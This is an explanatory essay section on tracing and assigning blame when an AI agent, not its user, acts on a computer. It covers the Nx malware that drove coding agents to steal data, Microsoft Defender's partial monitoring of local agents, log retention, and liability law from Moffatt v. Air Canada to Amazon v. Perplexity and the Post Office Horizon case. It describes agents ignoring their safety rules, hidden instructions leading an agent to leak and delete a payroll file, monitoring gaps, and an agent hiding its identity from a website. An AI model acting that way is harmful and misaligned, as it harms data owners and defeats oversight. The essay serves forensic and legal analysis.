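In the third case, the instructions came from malware. Kurmi (2025) reports that an attacker compromised Nx, a popular tool for building software, on 26 August 2025. The malicious versions were available for just over five hours. On computers that installed them, the malware used AI coding tools already present, including Claude and Gemini, to help find and steal data. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that the malware then published the stolen data from the victim's own GitHub account.

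Account names would therefore have pointed to the victim on both the computer and GitHub. A transcript would probably also have listed the malware's prompt as the user's. An investigator would have needed the process ancestry to see that malware, not the developer, had started the AI tool.

The AI tools' contribution is less clear. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* cites tests in which agents sometimes ignored their safety rules, with success rates that varied between versions of the prompt. Evidence that the malware called an agent on a computer therefore doesn't prove that the agent found the stolen files.

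### Microsoft's combined records

Microsoft tries to do much of this matching in advance. In Windows 365 for Agents, Microsoft combines records from four services:

- Agent 365 holds the user's original prompt and the agent's execution of the task.
- Entra holds the sign-ins of both the person and the agent.
- Defender holds threat signals and security events from the session.
- Purview, which manages data protection and compliance, holds records of access to data.

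Microsoft describes the result as a unified audit trail "from user request to agent action" that includes prompts, tool use and outcomes. Since only agents can use these machines, an investigator would have little need to check for human input. But the records Microsoft lists don't include the text of the documents an agent reads, which is where a hidden instruction would be.

Agents on people's own computers get much less monitoring. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), a guide for the security company Compass Security, describes two settings that an administrator has to turn on. One lets Defender collect data through interfaces that an agent's maker provides, and the other inspects the network requests of agents that have no such interface. Microsoft's device management policy turns on only the first, so the administrator needs a script to turn on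 the second.

In early November, Defender supported four agents this way: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. The feature was available only in Defender's beta channel, and Scalzi advised testing it on a few computers first. Defender can discover more than 20 kinds of local agent, but discovering an agent is different from recording what it does. On 17 November, Microsoft announced in *Ignite 2026* (2026) that it was extending this protection for local agents on Windows.

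For supported agents, Defender receives the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and the response afterwards. An investigator would want records of all three, but Microsoft designed the feature to catch hidden instructions as they arrive. Microsoft describes a quick check at each of these points rather than continuous monitoring, and says Defender records what it detects. If Defender detected nothing wrong with Maya's PowerShell command, this feature might not have kept a record of it.

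Defender stores other data about local agents in several tables. KQL Search's *Hunt for local AI Agent activity with Agent Info* has a query that finds the agent in one table, looks up a second identifier in another and uses it to find tool calls in a third, CloudAppEvents. If the agent is missing from any of the three, the query returns nothing for it. As published, the query also covers only agents listed in the first table in the past day, so an investigator looking into an older incident would have to change it. An investigator could easily mistake an empty result for evidence that no agent was involved.

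Licences can limit the evidence too. Scalzi says a company may need the Agent 365 add-on or Microsoft's E7 plan, which includes it. Miller (2026), an independent analyst, reported in June in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that the features for local agents would also require Defender for Endpoint Plan 2. In July, Microsoft moved some of its security features for cloud agents to Agent 365, and Miller (2026) noted that this raised customers' costs.

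Microsoft wrote in an October 2026 post, *Microsoft on securing the agentic insider*, that security systems "can reliably observe the actions of the agents". That may be nearly true on a Cloud PC built for the purpose, but it is too strong a claim for local agents, since the closest monitoring covered four products in a beta release.

### The case for recording less

A company could keep every prompt, reply and tool result for years to be ready for any incident, but doing so would have several drawbacks.

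One problem is volume. Willison (2025), a software developer, had 379 megabytes of Claude Code transcripts on one computer in October 2025. If 5,000 employees each had that much, the company would hold about 1.9 terabytes. Disks of that size are cheap, but services that process and search security logs often charge by volume. Security Risk Advisors complains that agents' logs can be expensive to process and store while adding little useful information.

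Transcripts are also dangerous to collect. Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, warns that they can contain passwords, internal addresses and sensitive business details. Copying all the transcripts to one server would let an intruder find this information in one place.

Keeping prompts for investigations also affects employees' privacy. Activity Explorer in Microsoft Purview, which Microsoft describes as a central place for investigations, can show prompts, responses and the user's identity if the company has set the right permissions and policies. People ask AI systems about their health, their debts and their managers, and an employer that keeps every prompt in case a file goes missing can read those questions too.

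Collecting more traces doesn't always help. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogued the traces that AI systems leave and found that many have no established method of analysis.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends collecting as much of an agent's context as possible, because manipulated text may be gone after the incident. It gives six months as the minimum time to keep logs. Claude Code keeps them for 30 days by default, and the built-in storage Microsoft previewed for Defender in November keeps them for 90. If Maya's company discovered the upload after four months, the records of it could be gone from both.

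Good records can also help employees. If Maya's agent followed a hidden instruction, the transcript is probably the best evidence that she didn't give the order.

A company could reasonably keep a brief entry for each tool call longer than the full transcripts. An entry with the time, session, file and type of approval takes little space and reveals little about the employee, so the company could keep it for six months or longer. It could encrypt the transcripts, delete them sooner and require two people to agree before anyone opens one. After four months, an investigator could still see from the brief entries that the agent deleted the spreadsheet, but could no longer read the text that caused it to do so.

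## What attribution decides in disputes over liability

Suppose the investigator concludes that agent session 7c4f sent the payroll spreadsheet out and deleted it. Maya's colleagues want compensation for the leak of their pay details, and the company wants to recover its costs. None of them can sue the agent. It owns nothing, and the law doesn't treat it as a person who can owe money, so a person or company has to bear the loss.

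| Party | What a record naming the agent could change | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya, the user | Helps to show that she didn't type the command | Whether she ordered it or used the agent carelessly |
| Her employer | Makes it harder to blame a rogue employee | Whether it protected the payroll data properly |
| The agent's maker | Connects its product to the damage | Whether the product was defective |
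| The operating system's maker | Very little, beyond showing that the logging worked | Whether the system should have contained the agent |
| An outside attacker | Gives investigators a reason to check what the agent read | Who the attacker is |

### When an automated act counts as a person's

The clearest rules on automated acts come from contract law. In the United States, the main source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it.

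Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the other side may prove this in any manner. The drafters' official comment says that a person's acts include those of an "electronic agent", which it treats as a tool. If a company programs its computer to reorder stock when supplies run low, the purchase order is the company's, just as if an employee had typed it.

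The Massachusetts Legislature's version of *Section 14* lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. Section 14's drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine.

If the company lets Maya's agent buy office supplies and it orders 500 boxes of paper, the company can't escape the contract just by showing that agent01 placed the order. The record might even help the seller by connecting agent01 to the company.

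Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them.

The Future of Privacy Forum says this section may protect people whose shopping agents buy the wrong thing. Its wording seems narrower, because it covers errors "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's agent. If the shopping agent is Maya's own tool, its mistake doesn't obviously fit. A court might first have to decide whether the agent is hers or its maker's.

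The Forum also suggests that companies log an agent's actions, partly to show that the user authorised the agent. A log that Maya might use to clear her name could therefore also be evidence against her.

UETA wouldn't settle the dispute over the spreadsheet, because it covers only transactions between two or more people, and deleting a file isn't one. Its drafters also assumed that electronic agents would stay within their programming. They expected that courts might have to interpret the definition of an electronic agent differently if machines became able to act autonomously.

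### Why "the agent did it" is a weak excuse

A Canadian tribunal considered a version of this excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had given a passenger incorrect information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because otherwise a company could keep the savings from automation and leave its customers to pay for the mistakes.

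The same argument applies to a user, though less strongly. Maya chose to run the agent and gave it access to her folder. If she had told it to send the spreadsheet out, using an agent would be no more of an excuse than using a script. But she may have had no reason to expect hidden instructions, and her employer may have told her to use that agent.

Negligence law can take account of these differences. The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* notes that liability may depend on what was foreseeable and whether someone took reasonable care. For Maya, relevant facts would include the permissions she gave the agent, any warnings she saw and whether she had switched off its checks, none of which can be determined from the name agent01 in a log.

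### The employer's stake in the answer

Employers are often liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but there are limits. In 2014, Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. He held a grudge over a disciplinary matter and tried to frame another employee by using that person's details. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta and not the company's business.

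That ruling gives Maya's employer a reason to prefer that the leak be attributed to her rather than to an agent. The company might avoid liability for her wrongdoing if she leaked the spreadsheet out of spite, but this defence would be much harder to make if an agent that the company had approved leaked it while tidying a folder. The company also runs the audit trail and usually chooses the investigator, so Maya would have good reason to ask for an independent copy of the records.

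Under European data protection law, the company gains less by blaming her. The company is responsible for keeping its payroll data secure whether the threat is an employee, an agent or an outsider. It normally has to report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, which may be before anyone knows who caused it. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate, and that it was not excused merely because outsiders carried out the attack.

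### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, issued the most direct recent ruling on agents that act through a user's account in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

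Amazon's main complaint was that the Assistant didn't identify itself. A browser normally sends each website a short description of itself, called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon won at first, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the access because Amazon hadn't authorised it, even if Amazon's customers had.

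At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on Stockopedia. The court cancelled the order on 4 August without needing to answer that question, on the grounds that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

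The court was also concerned that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, users who had asked the Assistant to shop for them might be guilty of helping it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to make these users criminals.

The ruling depends heavily on how Comet works. Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's, and the judges left open whether, in another case, Perplexity might have enough control to count as gaining entry itself. Shumaker, another law firm, concludes that a system's architecture may matter more to liability than whether its maker calls it "agentic". An agent that runs on its maker's servers and signs in to Amazon from there would be a harder case. The court also declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of civil law that includes negligence.

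Identification and legal responsibility are therefore separate questions. With an accurate user-agent string, Amazon would have known that an agent was shopping, but the same computer would still have been contacting its servers. Amazon mainly wanted the information so it could block the agent.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, it may have the different set of facts that the judges allowed for.

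Amazon had just blocked Meta's agent, Muse, which it says also fails to identify itself. In its notice, Amazon tells shoppers that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Under that theory, the customer could be in breach of contract.

### Employee discipline and criminal intent

Some decisions depend on what Maya herself did, and there a record that separates her from the agent is most valuable.

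In Britain, an employer that dismisses someone for misconduct must genuinely believe the person did it, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. If Maya's employer dismissed her because the log named her account, without checking whether an agent was running, a tribunal could well find the dismissal unfair. In most US states, employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so she might lose her job there on the same record.

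A better record could also count against her. If her employer had banned agents, an entry naming agent01 might clear her of deleting the spreadsheet but show that she broke the ban.

Criminal cases require a higher standard of proof. A prosecutor normally has to prove beyond reasonable doubt both what the defendant did and what they intended. If agent.exe started the PowerShell command, Maya's lawyer can argue that she neither typed it nor wanted it. The prosecutor would then need evidence of her instructions, such as the transcript. If the transcript shows that she ordered the upload, the agent's involvement won't help her.

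Some computer offences also cover recklessness. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a person who knowingly does something unauthorised to a computer can be guilty if they are reckless about damaging its data. A user who deliberately sent an agent into someone else's system couldn't defend themselves by saying that the agent chose the exact command.

### Product defects in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An agent already on the market before then generally stays under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring it under the new ones.

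The directive expressly treats software, including operating systems and AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it wasn't negligent, and it can't use its terms of service to exclude that liability.

However, the directive wouldn't cover the loss of Maya's spreadsheet. Only natural persons can claim, so her employer can't. The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data only if nobody uses it for professional purposes, which rules out a payroll file. It also doesn't treat a breach of privacy alone as damage, so Maya's colleagues would have to rely mainly on data protection law.

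If the agent had deleted her family photos from the same folder, she might have a claim. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If she could restore the photos from a backup for free, she might have no material loss to claim for.

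Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds once she has made her claim plausible. The disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate. For an agent, it might include transcripts and stored copies of the model's calls.

A court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose.
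- Maya shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

Another, broader presumption covers technically complex cases. If Maya faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its link to the damage, even after disclosure, she needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

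A record naming the agent would be useful here, because otherwise the maker could suggest that Maya deleted the photos herself. Disclosure may not replace such a record, since it covers only evidence that the maker has, and many agents keep their transcripts only on the user's computer or delete them after a few weeks. Limiting disclosure to what a maker has could give it an incentive to keep less, but a maker with no records would find it harder to rebut a presumption against it.

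An outside attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability. If a defect in the agent let hidden instructions take control of it, the maker would still owe Maya the full amount and could try to recover it from the attacker. But a court could reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage, for example if she had switched off the agent's permission checks.

The operating system's maker could share liability if a defect in its containment helped cause the damage. Microsoft's warning that nobody should yet treat MXC's profiles as a security boundary might affect how much safety a user could expect from the preview. A missing "agent" field in the audit trail is a much less promising basis for a claim, because it makes the deletion harder to explain but didn't cause it.

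### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The EU originally planned to start with the Annex III uses in August 2026.

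An ordinary desktop agent that tidies folders or edits code isn't high-risk. Annex III covers particular uses, including choosing job applicants, evaluating employees and deciding whether people qualify for credit or public benefits. If Maya's company used a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, that use would probably be high-risk. The company could also take on the legal duties of the agent's provider, because it would have changed the agent's intended purpose.

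Even then, Article 12 might not produce the record Maya needs. It requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it doesn't generally require them to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The Act does require the names of the people who checked the results of certain remote biometric systems, which shows that its drafters could have required names in other cases too.

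The logging duty also affects product liability. According to the new directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a court should be able to presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. The law doesn't require such logging for most desktop agents.

### Logs as evidence in court

Courts usually admit computer logs readily. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must offer enough evidence for a court to find that an item is what the party claims. For a log, this can mean describing the system that made it and showing that the system produces accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify this in writing, and matching hashes can authenticate a copy.

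A certificate for Maya's log would confirm that Windows recorded a deletion under her account, but not that she deleted the file herself.

The rule against hearsay is another possible obstacle. It generally excludes out-of-court statements used to prove that what they assert is true. The rule has an exception for records that a business makes routinely at about the time of the events, unless the circumstances suggest that the records are untrustworthy. Automatic logs may not need the exception. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker placed by a computer program wasn't hearsay, because no person had made the statement.

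A transcript is more complicated, because it mixes several kinds of evidence:

- Maya's request is her own statement, which an opponent can normally use against her.
- Hidden instructions in a document are somebody else's words, but a lawyer could introduce them to show what the agent read, whether or not they are true.
- A tool call is machine output and could be treated like other automatic records.
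- The model's explanation of why it deleted the file is also machine output, but nobody can cross-examine the model about it.

The US federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply the reliability test for expert evidence to some machine-generated conclusions that a party offers without an expert. A Windows event would probably raise few concerns under the rule, but a tool's conclusion that an agent was 90% likely to have caused a deletion would face much closer scrutiny.

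Maya could also argue that someone had altered the transcript. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected their records cryptographically or made tampering evident. A judge might still admit an unprotected transcript and let the two sides argue over how much weight it deserves.

Suppose the company tells the court that "a person approves every file our agents send outside". Zhao proposes a useful test for such claims. One authenticated exception contradicts the claim, but supporting it takes evidence that the records cover every file sent. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's chat interface has logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The confirmation proves only that the interface logged it, not what the user intended or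 who is legally responsible.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The best-known example of an organisation trusting its computer records over people is the British Post Office's use of Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. Between 2000 and 2014, it prosecuted more than 700 people using evidence from the system.

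In a 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in the Horizon software had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He called the original version, used until 2010, "not remotely robust". Fujitsu's staff could also insert, change or delete a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, although the Post Office had publicly denied this for years.

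The trial showed how such changes could look like the branch's own. A witness for the Post Office first said that transactions inserted remotely into the original system would be recognisable by their counter number. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that Fujitsu staff had sometimes inserted them through the branch's own counter, and a Fujitsu manager then accepted that this was possible. A subpostmaster looking at the branch's records could not have told those entries from ordinary ones.

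A smaller incident is even closer to Maya's. In 2012, the records for a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, appeared to show that the subpostmaster had reversed a payment, which he denied. Helen Rose, a Post Office security analyst, examined the case in a 2013 report. Fuller logs from Fujitsu showed that Horizon had reversed the payment automatically after a connection failed. The version of the records that Post Office staff normally used did not include this information.

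In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability or disclosed problems it knew about. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more.

English law had made the Post Office's task easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, called it impractical. Courts went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant can challenge the presumption, but the organisation that runs the system often holds the evidence of a fault. Subpostmasters couldn't see Fujitsu's internal records of known errors.

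Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed. The ministry wanted to focus on evidence that software generates and exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages. An audit trail could arguably fall into either category.

Requiring prosecutors to prove that a computer was reliable would have helped the subpostmasters, but it might not help Maya, because Windows is working properly when it records her agent's deletion under her account. Her account name doesn't prove that she did it. To challenge the assumption that she did, she would need records showing that an agent was running, and her employer or the agent's maker may be the only one who has them.
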